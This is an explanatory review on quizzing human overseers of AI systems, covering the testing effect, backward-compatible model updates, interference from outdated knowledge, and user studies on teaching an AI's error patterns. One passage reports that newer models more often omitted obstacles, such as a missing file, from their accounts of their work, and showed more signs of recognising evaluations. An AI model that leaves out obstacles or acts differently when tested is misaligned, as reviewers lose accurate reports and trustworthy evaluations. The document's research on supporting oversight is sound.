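People who know a subject generally learn more about it. The Learning Scientists' *Prior Knowledge and Retrieval Practice* (2022) discusses research by Witherby and Carpenter on this "rich-get-richer" effect, in which prior knowledge predicts how much new information people learn in the same domain. But this could be true however they study. To find out whether experts gain less from a quiz, one has to compare two differences. If T and R are average final scores after testing and after restudy, and H and L stand for high and low prior knowledge, the question is whether

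(T_H − R_H) − (T_L − R_L)

is negative, zero or positive. A negative value means that people who already know a lot benefit less.

Fraundorf and colleagues list four correlational studies, which disagree on whether prior knowledge changes the benefit of retrieval practice. In *The Effects of Retrieval Practice and Prior Topic Knowledge on Test Performance*, Cogliano and colleagues followed 41 undergraduates in an educational psychology class. On exam items they hadn't practised, the students did better in topics they had known well beforehand, but on practised items they did about equally well in both kinds of topic. The quiz therefore helped most in the topics they had known least about. Carpenter and colleagues instead found larger benefits for students who knew more. Glaser and Richter, and Xiaofeng and colleagues, found no relation.

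None of these studies controlled what people knew at the start. Students who know more about a topic may also be more interested in it, work harder or have better study habits, and any of these could change how much a quiz helps them. The study with 41 students compared practised items with unpractised ones, so some of the catching up may have come from seeing the material again. Seeing it again would probably help most in unfamiliar topics.

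Buchin and Mulligan (2023), in *Retrieval-Based Learning and Prior Knowledge*, avoided the first problem by creating the prior knowledge themselves. They randomly assigned online participants to three days of training on several topics in one of two academic domains. The participants then read new scientific texts from each domain, so each person was relatively knowledgeable in one and a novice in the other. They practised the texts in two rounds, either by restudying them or by answering questions with detailed feedback. Two days later, they took a final test on both domains.

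The training worked, and people remembered substantially more from texts in their trained domain. Recall practice also beat restudy, although people found it more effortful. Its advantage was larger for questions about the text itself than for transfer questions, but nearly the same in both domains. In the formula, both T and R rose with knowledge, and the difference between them hardly changed.

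Other experiments had similar results. Macaluso (2024), in *Background Topic Knowledge as a Possible Moderator of the Testing Effect*, gave some college students background material before they studied texts on a topic. In two experiments with a test a week later, the benefit of quizzing did not seem to depend on this background, though feedback mattered. Gupta, Pan and Rickard (2021), in *Prior episodic learning and the efficacy of retrieval practice*, varied familiarity with the material itself by having people study each item between one and eight times before practising it. The advantage of testing over restudy was about the same however many times they had studied the item.

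Retrieval practice may, however, require some prior knowledge to work. In *The Testing Effect for Visual Materials Depends on Preexisting Knowledge*, Ferreira and Wimber (2023) had people learn words paired with pictures. In two experiments the pictures were meaningless squiggles, and in two others they were ordinary objects such as a mug or a key. Recalling the objects helped people remember them a week later, at least on a test designed to measure conscious recollection. Recalling the squiggles never helped, and in the first experiment, with 48 people, restudy gave better results after a week even though the recall group had feedback. Ferreira and Wimber propose that recall strengthens new memories by connecting them with what people already know. If so, a newcomer might gain little from practising recall of an error pattern that looks arbitrary to them, such as a scanner tool's failures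 on one kind of image, while a radiologist who could see what the images had in common might gain more.

### Why experts might still gain less

Three days of training can give people a useful stock of facts, but an expert has usually applied such facts thousands of times over many years and recognises whole situations at a glance. The training was also directly relevant to the texts that followed. An expert reviewer's knowledge is less directly relevant to the quiz, because it concerns contracts or brain scans and the quiz concerns the AI system. Buchin and Mulligan's results make it less likely that knowledge in general cancels the benefit of recall, but they don't show whether twenty years in a profession would.

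The argument about complexity rests on cognitive load theory, which predicts that experts should often gain more than novices. Chen and colleagues argue that a difficulty can overload a novice and still help someone who knows enough to treat many elements as one. *Relations between the worked example and generation effects* (2016) reports a trigonometry experiment that fits this. On an immediate test, novices did better after receiving a lot of guidance, and more knowledgeable students did better after producing solutions themselves. But a lawyer's expertise makes the contract simpler for her, and it may not make the agent any simpler. With the rule about missing files and scanned indexes, she may have to keep as many elements in mind as a trainee.

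Experts might gain less for at least three reasons, none of which these laboratory studies tested on overseers. The first is that ordinary work may already provide the practice. If the lawyer corrects an agent's misread dates every day, she has recalled that fault hundreds of times, and since the first recall usually helps most, a quiz would add almost nothing. A quiz could add more for a fault that occurs twice a year, or for one she regularly fails to notice, since work gives her neither practice nor feedback on a fault she doesn't notice.

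Experts may also score so high that no benefit is visible. Suppose a quiz halves the number of facts people forget, compared with rereading. A novice who would remember 50 per cent after rereading remembers 75 per cent after the quiz, a gain of 25 points. An expert who would remember 94 per cent after rereading remembers 97 per cent after the quiz, a gain of three points that a small trial could easily miss. Harder questions or a longer delay would make the expert's gain easier to see, but they wouldn't make the quiz more useful if the job requires only the easy facts.

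The third reason is that experts can often answer without remembering anything about the system. Asked what the agent does when a file is missing, the lawyer might reason that any competent assistant would mention it. If the agent doesn't, her quick, confident answer is wrong. If it does, she is right, but she still hasn't practised recalling how the agent behaves. On Karpicke's account of why recall helps, an answer like that may do little for her memory.

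Feedback can correct wrong answers, and Fraundorf and colleagues note that it works particularly well on false memories, as opposed to failures to remember anything. But feedback can't show whether a correct answer came from memory or from professional common sense. To find that out, a quiz for experts needs questions on which a good lawyer who had never seen the agent would predict the wrong answer.

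## Experiments on replacing old knowledge when the system changes

In most research on testing, the right answers stay the same between the quiz and the final test. But a supplier may change an AI agent overnight, making some of an overseer's answers wrong. A reviewer who has practised an old answer until it comes to mind at once may then struggle to unlearn it. AI researchers have studied how updates affect people's decisions, but they didn't use quizzes. Memory researchers have studied how recalling an old answer affects learning a new one, using word pairs and films rather than AI systems.

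Refusing all updates wouldn't solve the problem. Hatherley describes how a system gets worse as the world becomes less like the data it learned from. For example, a hospital may replace its records software, or wealthier people with different illnesses may move into the area. Developers usually respond by retraining the system on newer data, but even a small retraining can change its behaviour a lot, sometimes for the worse.

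### Compatible and incompatible updates

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to people who work with AI systems. They imagine a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. It is right 95 per cent of the time, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor may now make errors that she didn't make before, even though the system is more accurate overall.

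An update is locally compatible with someone's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the person trusts the AI and the old version was right. Write h₁(x) and h₂(x) for the actions that the old and new versions recommend in case x. Let A(x, u) be true if u is an appropriate action in that case. As before, m(x) is true if the person trusts the AI there. The update is locally compatible if, for every x,

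[m(x) ∧ A(x, h₁(x))] ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". New errors in cases that the person doesn't trust the AI with can't break the condition, because she makes her own decision there anyway. The same update can therefore be compatible with a suspicious doctor's mental model and incompatible with a trusting doctor's.

A supplier with thousands of customers can't track what each of them believes. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a globally compatible update, which drops m(x) and requires the new version to be right wherever the old one was. Few updates will manage that, so they use a score:

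C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

To test ordinary retraining, researchers trained one model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. They did this with two types of model for predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. The replacement was better overall every time, but C, the share of its predecessor's correct answers that it also got right, ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. This means it got between 24 and 60 per cent of those cases wrong. The increase in training data was probably bigger than in most commercial updates, so these scores may exaggerate the usual disruption.

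Developers can reduce this problem by changing how they train the new version. Training normally minimises a loss L, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Bansal and colleagues instead minimise L + λD, where D penalises errors in cases that the old version got right, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. They could raise compatibility part of the way without losing much accuracy, but getting close to full compatibility reduced accuracy more.

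### How people coped with an update

Bansal and colleagues studied how an update affects people by having crowd workers play a web game in which they judged whether box-like objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Workers who accepted it earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed, but earned nothing for doing so. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so a worker who always accepted its answer would earn, on average, 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object. To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares. The true labels were random, so nobody could become an expert in the task itself.

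After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. For one group, the errors stayed in the same region. For another, they shrank to part of it, such as small blue squares, so there were no new errors. For the third, the update was incompatible, and Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. Compared with having no update, workers did better with a compatible update and worse with the incompatible one. Results in the incompatible group dipped after the change, then recovered as workers learned the new pattern.

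The payoffs show how bad the dip could be. Someone who knows the original error region perfectly accepts 80 of every 100 objects and earns $3.20. Suppose that after the update all 15 of Marvin's errors fall outside that region, and she hasn't noticed. She still accepts 80 objects, but 65 are now right and 15 are wrong, so she earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents.

The workers could recover because they found out after every object whether they had been right. A lawyer who approves a bad contract summary may not hear about the mistake for a year. The workers also didn't take any quizzes. The game excluded domain knowledge on purpose, so we can't tell from it whether an expert reviewer would adapt faster or more slowly than a crowd worker.

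### A quiz with the old answer key

This invented example involves a quiz. A reviewer oversees an agent that handles 1,000 cases a month. She knows that it makes mistakes only on the 200 cases with handwritten notes. She checks all 200 perfectly and approves the other 800 without looking. Then the supplier updates the agent.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 cases | 100 | 60 |
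| Errors in the 200 cases she checks | 100 | 20 |
| Errors in the 800 cases she approves unchecked | 0 | 40 |
| Errors that slip through | 0 | 40 |

The agent's accuracy has risen from 90 to 94 per cent, but the accuracy of the work that leaves the office has fallen from 100 to 96 per cent. Half of the cases she checked used to be wrong and now only one in ten is, so she has good reason to think the update was a success.

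The compatibility score, C, wouldn't alarm anyone either. If version 1 also made the 20 errors that remain in her region, version 2 is right on 860 of the 900 cases that version 1 got right, so C is about 0.96. But all 40 new errors are in cases where she trusts the agent.

Suppose she also takes a monthly quiz on whether the agent would get a given case right, and nobody has revised the answer key since version 1. She gets full marks. A colleague who understands version 2 perfectly would disagree with the key on 120 of the 1,000 cases, because the update introduced 40 errors and fixed 80. He would average 88 per cent on a quiz drawn evenly from all the cases, so a manager who relied on the scores would send him for retraining instead of her.

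She would have missed the 40 errors even without the quiz. But the quiz does harm by regularly giving her what looks like official confirmation of a belief that is no longer true, and the recall practice makes that belief easier to remember. She will probably take longer to find out that it is wrong.

Correcting the key helps only if the new errors have a pattern that a person can recognise. If all 40 errors are in a group of 100 cases with, say, foreign currencies, she can catch everything again by checking 300 cases a month instead of 200. If they are scattered at random through the 800 cases, she can't learn from a quiz which ones to check, and the firm needs some other control.

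### A current update with mixed results

Real updates can also improve some behaviors and worsen others. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A reviewer who relied on the older model to mention such obstacles would now be too quick to assume there were none when a new model didn't mention any.

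OpenAI also added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions. The model's behaviour therefore depends on the product around it as well as the version, so a quiz has to describe the set-up that reviewers use. Because a result like "more often" describes a change in frequency, the right answer to a quiz question may be that the agent sometimes leaves the obstacle out, so the reviewer has to check every time.

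A firm may do better to build its answer key from cases in its own work than to copy it from the supplier's published tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the supplier's results could be a poor guide to everyday use. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

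### When nobody can say why the behaviour changed

Even a firm that knows what changed may not know why. Hatherley calls this problem "update opacity", where experts who inspect a system can't explain why its output for an input differs from the previous version's. Ordinary opacity concerns a single version. A tool that highlights the part of a scan behind today's diagnosis may reduce ordinary opacity, but it doesn't explain why the previous version gave a different diagnosis last month.

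Hatherley argues that the problem is worst for users who know the old version well and are confident with it, and that it will prolong the period in which they make avoidable mistakes. Some may defer to the new version just because it is newer. A human colleague who changes her mind can at least explain why if asked. This argument is philosophical, and no experiment has measured the delay, but it is consistent with the dip in the Marvin game.

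How much this matters to overseers depends on whether they need to know why a system fails. To catch the 40 errors in the example, the reviewer needs to know that version 2 fails on foreign currencies, and she can learn that without knowing what happened in the retraining. But reasons help people generalise. If she has seen the agent fail once each on dollars, yen and francs, and has no explanation, she must either guess whether it also fails on dates in foreign formats or test more cases.

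One remedy Hatherley considers is for developers to give users an "update card" that lists changes in accuracy, known limits and error boundaries. Such a card may be too general to help with a particular decision, and it adds to what users have to read. If the system changes every other day, nobody can keep the cards up to date. Quizzes have the same problem. They work for separate updates, because somebody can rewrite the questions each time, but they work poorly for continuous retraining.

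### How old answers get in the way

Memory researchers call the reviewer's difficulty after an update proactive interference, which occurs when older, competing information makes it harder to learn or recall something new. In a companion review led by Zachary Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues give the example of people struggling to remember where they left their phone this morning because they have left it in so many other places before. Interference can also work in the other direction, when new knowledge makes old knowledge harder to recall.

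People also recall things more easily in surroundings like those where they learned them. This usually helps, but an agent may look exactly the same after an update. The same screen and the same kind of folder then cue the old answer.

Recall practice can add to the interference through retrieval-induced forgetting, in which recalling one item makes its competitors harder to recall. Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994) had people learn examples of several categories, such as fruits, and then practise recalling some examples from some of the categories. On the final test, people remembered the practised examples best. They remembered the other examples from those categories less well than examples from categories they hadn't practised at all. In a medical example from Fraundorf and colleagues, a physician who thinks of a heart attack whenever a patient has chest pain strengthens that connection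 and becomes less likely to consider a tear in the aorta.

If an overseer has heard about the new behaviour only once, in an email, a quiz with an outdated answer key could therefore preserve the old answer and also make the new one harder to recall. By the same logic, practising the new answer should gradually suppress the old one. The old answer may still return, since people sometimes remember things later that they couldn't recall before. A reviewer who answers correctly in the week after an update could fall back on the old answer months later.

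### When recalling the old answer helps

A firm may still have reason to ask about the old version after a system changes. In the forward testing effect, recalling material that people have already learned improves their learning of whatever comes next. *Retrieval Potentiates New Learning* (Chan, Meissner and Davis, 2018) combined the research on this effect and found that testing reliably helped people learn new material, either because they recalled more of it or because they mixed in fewer of the old answers. The circumstances strongly affected whether testing helped or did harm. Of the explanations the paper compared, the data gave considerable support to the idea that people connect the new material with the old.

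*Testing Can Counteract Proactive Interference by Integrating Competing Information* (Wahlheim, 2015) studied something close to an update. People learned a list of word pairs, then either restudied the pairs or were tested on them. In a second list, some of the first words came back with a new partner, as if "knee – bone" had become "knee – bend". On the final test, people tried to recall the newer partner and said whether they remembered that it had changed. They remembered the change more often for pairs they had been tested on. Compared with pairs that had no earlier version, having learned the old pair improved recall of the new one when people remembered the change, but impaired it when they didn't.

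People can't be randomly assigned to remember a change, so part of this difference may come from some pairs being easier than others. But the experimenters did control whether people took a test or restudied, and that affected how often they remembered the change.

An experiment on eyewitnesses seems to contradict this. In *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility*, Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009) showed people an episode of a television thriller. Some people answered questions about it, while others did an unrelated task. Everyone then heard a summary of the episode that contained some false details. On the final test, both younger and older adults were more likely to repeat the false details if they had answered questions before the summary, although one would expect that practice to help them resist the errors.

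In both experiments, recalling the original information seems to have made people better at learning what came afterwards. The later information was the correct answer on the final test of the word pairs, but it was false in the thriller experiment. After a system update, the later information is normally correct, so the same effect that can make a witness's memory less accurate could help people learn what has changed.

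A reviewer who takes a quiz on the old version and then reads a colleague's mistaken message about the new one may learn the mistake particularly well. A warning seems to protect people. In a follow-up by Thomas, Bulevich and Chan (2010), *Testing Promotes Eyewitness Accuracy with a Warning*, people who were warned that the summary might be unreliable benefited from the earlier test. The outcome therefore depends on whether people notice that two pieces of information conflict and know which one to believe.

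Timing may matter too. In the seven experiments in *Interfering Effects of Retrieval in Learning New Information* (Finn and Roediger, 2013), people learned to match faces with names. They then either recalled each name or restudied it, and immediately afterwards saw a new fact about the person, which in most of the experiments was a profession. They generally learned the new fact less well after recalling the name than after restudying it, possibly because they were still thinking about the name. A quiz that asks for the system's old behaviour and then shows the new one for two seconds could have the same problem.

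### Physicians and changed standards of care

Studies of physicians are more relevant here than word-pair experiments, which can't show whether outdated knowledge is a problem for experienced professionals. Standards of care change several times during a physician's career. In *The effect of changes in medical knowledge on examination performance*, Day, Norcini and colleagues (1988) analysed results from the American Board of Internal Medicine's 1980 recertification examination. Physicians who had finished their training longer ago did worse on questions about new or changing knowledge, but scores on questions about stable knowledge were about the same across age groups.

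The pattern suggests that these physicians had failed to keep up, because if ageing had weakened their memory in general, their scores should have fallen on both kinds of question. Despite their long experience, they could evidently be out of date on some points while the rest of their knowledge was sound.

The data are more than 45 years old, however, and physicians' continuing education has changed so much since then that Fraundorf and colleagues aren't sure the pattern would still hold. *Comparison of Certification and Recertification Examinee Performance on Multiple-Choice Items* notes that the examination was voluntary, so those who took it may have been unusually conscientious or confident. It also compared different physicians at one point in time. The older ones had trained longer ago, had treated more patients and perhaps had narrower practices, and any of these differences could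 have affected what they knew. Proactive interference would mean that they had learned the new standards but still thought of the old ones first, and we can't tell whether that happened or they had never learned the new ones.

Fraundorf and colleagues propose that medical boards label each question by whether the standard it tests has changed, and give physicians separate feedback on the two kinds. A firm could easily do the same. Suppose a quiz on an agent has 50 questions, 45 about behaviour that has stayed the same and five about behaviour that the last update changed. A reviewer who knows the old version perfectly and has never heard of the update would score 90 per cent overall, but separate scores would show 100 per cent on the unchanged behaviour and zero on the changed behaviour.

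People may know the new answer and still not act on it. The same review lists disagreement with a new standard, doubt about being able to apply it, and habit among the barriers that keep physicians from following it. A single experience can also have a lasting influence. In one study the review describes, physicians whose patient had a severe bleed while taking the blood thinner warfarin were about 20 per cent less likely to prescribe the drug to suitable patients for at least a year. Similarly, a lawyer who was once embarrassed by the agent's invented summary might keep looking for invented summaries long after the supplier has fixed the fault, and spend less time on checks that have become more useful.

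### What to put in a quiz after an update

The first quiz after an update should mention the old answer and mark it as obsolete. Reviewers who worked with the old version will probably think of that answer when they see a familiar folder, even if the quiz leaves it out, and they then need to remember that it no longer applies. In laboratory experiments, people who are told that some information is obsolete can give priority to remembering the rest. In a review, Fraundorf and colleagues hypothesize that physicians would retain current standards better if a test showed them the outdated ones, clearly labelled, than if it omitted them. Nobody has yet tested this in a medical board's programme or with an AI system.

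People may remember the old answer but forget the label. Older adults have particular trouble remembering where or when they learned something. Attaching a date or version number to the old answer and finishing with the new one should help. Reviewers who joined after the update have nothing to unlearn, so there is no reason to teach them the old answer.

Given Finn and Roediger's results, reviewers also need enough time to study the new answer. They then need a chance to recall it themselves later, so a quiz that only announces the change is not enough.

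The questions should also include both cases where the two versions behave differently and cases where they don't. In the 1,000-case example, the agent was right under both versions in 860 cases and wrong under both in 20. The update fixed 80 errors and introduced 40. If 20 quiz questions were drawn at random, there would be a 44 per cent chance that they included none of the 40 new errors, which are the ones reviewers miss, so someone has to choose those cases deliberately. The quiz also needs unchanged cases, because a reviewer who sees only changes may conclude that everything she knew is out of date.

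To find the contrasts, a firm can run both versions on the same files and look at where the outputs differ. It can do this without knowing the right answers, and then has to judge only the cases on which the versions disagree, though that may still be hard. Hatherley mentions sepsis, which has no universally agreed definition or test, so specialists might not be able to say which version's diagnosis is correct. The comparison would also miss errors that both versions make in the same way.

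Suppose the law firm's update, after which the agent reports missing files but sometimes merges similarly named contracts, arrived on 3 March. The firm has announced the change, and a week later it sends its reviewers this question:

> A folder lists twelve contracts. The ninth file is missing. The fourth and fifth are leases signed by Harlow Ltd and Harlow Holdings Ltd. What might you get back now, and what would you have got before 3 March?

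Before 3 March, the agent would have produced twelve summaries, one of them made up. Now it may produce ten summaries, one of which mixes up the two leases, and a note that the ninth file is missing. A second question can change only the name of one tenant, so that the right answer becomes eleven summaries and the note. The firm should ask again a month or two later with different folders, in case the old answer has come back.

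## User studies that teach and test people on an AI's policy

There is little research on quizzes about AI systems, but a few user studies come close. In most of them, people learn how a system behaves by predicting what it will do and then seeing what it does, and are later given new cases. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) tested the most detailed teaching method in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*. Their program teaches people a simulated robot's policy with a mixture of examples and quizzes, and they cite the testing effect as a reason for including the quizzes.

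### Inferring a robot's trade-offs from its routes

The robot delivers packages on a grid, moving one square at a time. It loses points for every move and for crossing mud, gains points for recharging its battery, and takes the route with the highest total:

reward = w₁ × (patches of mud) + w₂ × (recharges) + w₃ × (moves)

Learners know which three things count, but not their weights. In the paper's example, the weights are in the ratio −3 to 3.5 to −1, so a patch of mud lowers the score as much as three moves do.

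People have to work this out by watching the robot. In the first demonstration, it makes a detour of two extra moves to avoid a patch of mud. Write m for the cost of a patch of mud and a for the cost of a move. If the direct route has n moves, it costs na + m, and the detour costs (n + 2)a. The robot takes the cheaper route, so

(n + 2)a ≤ na + m, which means m ≥ 2a.

A viewer who follows this reasoning knows that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two moves, but she may think it is as large as the penalty for ten. In the second demonstration, avoiding the mud would take four extra moves, and the robot drives straight through, so m ≤ 4a. The true penalty, m = 3a, fits both demonstrations, since a two-move detour saves one point and a four-move detour would lose one.

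The viewer still knows only that the penalty for each patch of mud is between two and four moves, but this is enough for many predictions. On a grid, a detour always adds an even number of moves, so she will be right whenever the direct route crosses one patch. She may be wrong when it crosses three patches and the detour adds eight moves. The total mud penalty is then nine moves, so the robot goes around. If she thinks the penalty is 2.5 moves per patch, she gets a total of 7.5 and expects the robot to go through.

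### How the program adapts to the learner

In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier study by the same researchers, people watched demonstrations that the program had chosen in advance, on the assumption that they would learn everything each one implied. Lee and colleagues report that this method improved people's predictions about ideas taught late in the course but worsened those about ideas taught early. The course may have moved on from the early ideas too quickly.

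The newer program tests people after each lesson and keeps a running estimate of what they believe about the weights. The estimate is a particle filter, a large set of possible beliefs, each with its own probability. When a demonstration contradicts a belief, the program lowers that belief's probability, and lowers it more the worse the belief fits the demonstration. It doesn't rule the belief out, because the person may not have understood the demonstration.

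Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. The learner may believe that a patch of mud counts as one, three or five moves. Each piece of evidence against a belief cuts its probability to a quarter, and the program then rescales the probabilities to total 100 per cent. After both demonstrations, she takes a test and sends the robot through the mud instead of on a two-move detour.

| Cost of mud, as the learner may see it | At the start | After two demonstrations | After her wrong answer |
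|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 33% | 17% | 44% |
| Three moves (correct) | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Five moves | 33% | 17% | 11% |

Judging by her answer, she is as likely to think the penalty for mud is low as to have the right idea. The program therefore goes back to this point by showing her how her route differs from the robot's, giving another demonstration on an uncluttered map, and testing her again on a cluttered one. If she fails again, she gets more tests with feedback, but no more demonstrations, until she answers correctly. Then the next lesson starts.

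A firm could do something similar without the mathematics. If a reviewer predicts that the agent will report a missing file, the firm can next ask her about another missing file in a folder that looks quite different.

### What the trial found

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online and taught each of them the delivery task and a harder task in which the robot could pick up a skateboard that reduced the penalty for its later moves. Arbitrary shapes and colours stood in for the mud and the skateboard so that people couldn't rely on common sense.

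One group only watched demonstrations that the program had chosen in advance. Another also took tests and saw the right route if they made a mistake. The last group had remedial lessons as well. The median number of demonstrations and tests in every group was 11 for the delivery task and 22 for the skateboard task. Everyone then predicted the robot's route on six new maps for each task.

The researchers scored each prediction by its regret, which is the reward of the robot's best route minus the reward of the route the person predicted. A perfect prediction has a regret of zero. If the robot drives through a patch of mud and the person predicts a four-move detour, the regret is 4 − 3 = 1 point, and a more wasteful route would have a higher regret. The researchers rescaled the weights, so the averages below are not numbers of moves.

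| Teaching method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and feedback | 0.29 |
| Demonstrations, tests, feedback and remedial lessons | 0.24 |

These figures cover 204 people, 68 in each group. Regret was 43 per cent lower with the full method than with demonstrations only, the only statistically significant difference between groups (p = 0.027). Most of this reduction came from the skateboard task, where regret was 0.33 rather than 0.62. The researchers excluded two people from the remedial group. One passed every test during the lessons and so never saw a remedial test, and excluding this person probably made the method look slightly worse. The other failed so often that the researchers suspected inattention, and this exclusion probably made the method look better.

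Regret is a reasonable measure of how well people understand the robot's trade-offs, but it may miss mistakes that matter to an overseer. Suppose two routes score almost the same under the robot's objective, but one goes through a corridor where people are working. An overseer who predicts the wrong route has a regret close to zero, but a quiz should count this as a serious mistake.

### Whether the tests did the teaching

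The group with tests and feedback closed about 70 per cent of the gap between demonstrations alone and the full method. But its average didn't differ significantly from either of the others, so the tests may have helped a good deal or hardly at all.

The full method's advantage doesn't settle the question either, because people in that group did several things the first group didn't. They had to produce answers, found out what they had got wrong, saw examples that matched their mistakes, and couldn't move on until they had succeeded. Although the medians were equal, people who struggled got more practice than people who didn't. Drawing routes on a map may also take practice, and the people who had only watched demonstrations had done less of it before the final test.

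A study could isolate the effect of recall by pairing each learner with a reader who gets the same maps in the same order, but with the robot's route already drawn. Both would see examples chosen to fit the learner's mistakes, but only the learner would have to predict the route. A third group could take tests in an order the program chose for someone else, which would show how much the tailoring adds.

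The final test also came immediately after the lessons, when recall practice usually has little or no advantage over rereading. The trial could therefore have missed a benefit that would have appeared a week later. It is equally possible that the remedial group's lead would have disappeared by then.

### A test one day later

Narayan's thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (dated May 2025, online August 2026), added a delayed test to much the same course. In it, 39 people learned to predict what the robot would do in the skateboard task and in a taxi task that resembled the delivery task. During the lessons, 14 people answered ordinary prediction questions, another 13 answered them and explained their answers, and the other 12 saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and corrected it. Everyone took a test immediately after the lessons, and 30 people returned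 for a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

On average, the two groups that wrote explanations got more routes exactly right on the second test than on the first, while the group with ordinary questions got fewer right. According to the abstract, the findings "suggest" better retention from explaining and correcting. But the groups did not differ significantly on either test or in the change between them (p = 0.59 for exactly right answers and 0.23 for regret). Only 8 to 12 people per group returned, so one or two people could have produced the pattern. Five of the 13 people who had explained their answers dropped out, compared with two from each of the other groups, and those who stayed may have been more diligent.

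Narayan estimates that a proper study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. If people dropped out at the same rate, it would have to start with about 52 per group to end with 40. Even at that size, it wouldn't show whether quizzes beat rereading, because the study compares three kinds of quiz question, and every group predicted routes during the lessons and again in the immediate test.

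Narayan chose the wrong routes by looking up the mistakes that people had made most often in the trial by Lee and colleagues. This is a good way to write such questions, and a firm could do the same by collecting its reviewers' wrong predictions about an agent and building later questions around the most common one.

Of the 25 people who gave written explanations, 15 wrote mostly about costs and rewards, for instance that fetching an object would lengthen the trip too much to be worthwhile. These 15 generally predicted the robot better than people who said they had copied earlier examples or who only restated the robot's goal. Thinking about trade-offs may help, or people who are good at the task may tend to think that way. Asking a reviewer why she expects a certain output would at least show whether she has a rule in mind or remembers a similar folder.

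### Teaching people when to rely on a model

An overseer often needs to know only where a system goes wrong. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) taught crowd workers where a simulated AI failed at answering questions about Wikipedia passages. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. In each of nine lessons, workers answered a question, learned whether they and the AI were right, looked at two contrasting examples, and wrote down a rule about when to trust the AI. For each of 15 new questions, they then chose whether to answer it themselves or pass it to the AI without seeing its answer.

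Of the 50 workers, 25 wrote the right rules. Others wrote rules that were too broad, for example, that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. As a group, the 50 scored 58.2 out of 100 on a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers. A comparison group that had no lessons but could see the AI's answers scored 57.6.

Workers who had written the right rules scored higher than those who had written the wrong ones (62.8 against 53.5), but it is doubtful how much they used them. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 questions, so workers who passed questions to it at random would score about 47 on those questions. Workers with the right rules scored 53 on the questions they passed to it. Their advantage was larger on the questions they answered themselves, which may mean that they knew when to do so or that they were better readers. The rules stayed on the screen throughout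 the test, so forgetting can't explain why people didn't follow them, and the experiment didn't test whether people would have remembered them.

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to look for groups of cases in which people relied on a real AI system too much or too little, and a language model to describe each group in words. People then made a prediction for an example from each group, got feedback, and read the description. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, and the other was to answer multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. About 50 people took part in each version of the traffic-light experiment.

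| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lessons helped with traffic lights (p = 0.042) and made no difference with exam questions. A simpler course on traffic lights, with predictions and feedback but no descriptions, brought accuracy to 80.4 per cent, but this was not significantly better than no lessons. That course also used groups of cases from a different algorithm, so the lack of descriptions may not be why it did less well. As in the robot trial, though, there is good evidence for a complete course and none for the quiz alone.

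Mozannar and colleagues think the exam lessons failed partly because people were so much worse than the AI at the task, and partly because GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed doubt, so people already had a warning. People with more domain knowledge can improve their accuracy much more by learning the same fact about a system's errors. If the AI is right half the time on a topic, a person who would get 53 per cent right alone gains three points by ignoring the AI there, while an expert who would get 90 per cent right gains 40.

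### Which errors people can learn

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) re-examine the failed exam lessons. They argue that accuracy on the task was the wrong measure, because people may use an AI's answer that they know is probably wrong when they have no better one. They asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions. The participants then took lessons based on the same descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses and went through the questions again.

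This time 18 of the 20 people improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). But there was no comparison group, the questions were the same both times, and the second round came right after the lessons. People without graduate training in computer science gained more than those with it (20 percentage points against 11). Those without it may have had more to learn, and with so few people the difference could be chance.

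After the lessons, people were much better at judging when the AI would fail on general facts (from 13 to 87 per cent correct) but much worse on moral scenarios (from 64 to 12 per cent). They seem to have applied some of the descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. A quiz about an AI's faults therefore needs to include cases that only look like faults, or reviewers may learn to distrust sound work.

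Stringham and colleagues also propose two numbers for deciding which faults to teach. For any group of similar cases,

coverage = (errors in the group) / (all errors)

error ratio = (errors in the group) / (correct answers in the group)

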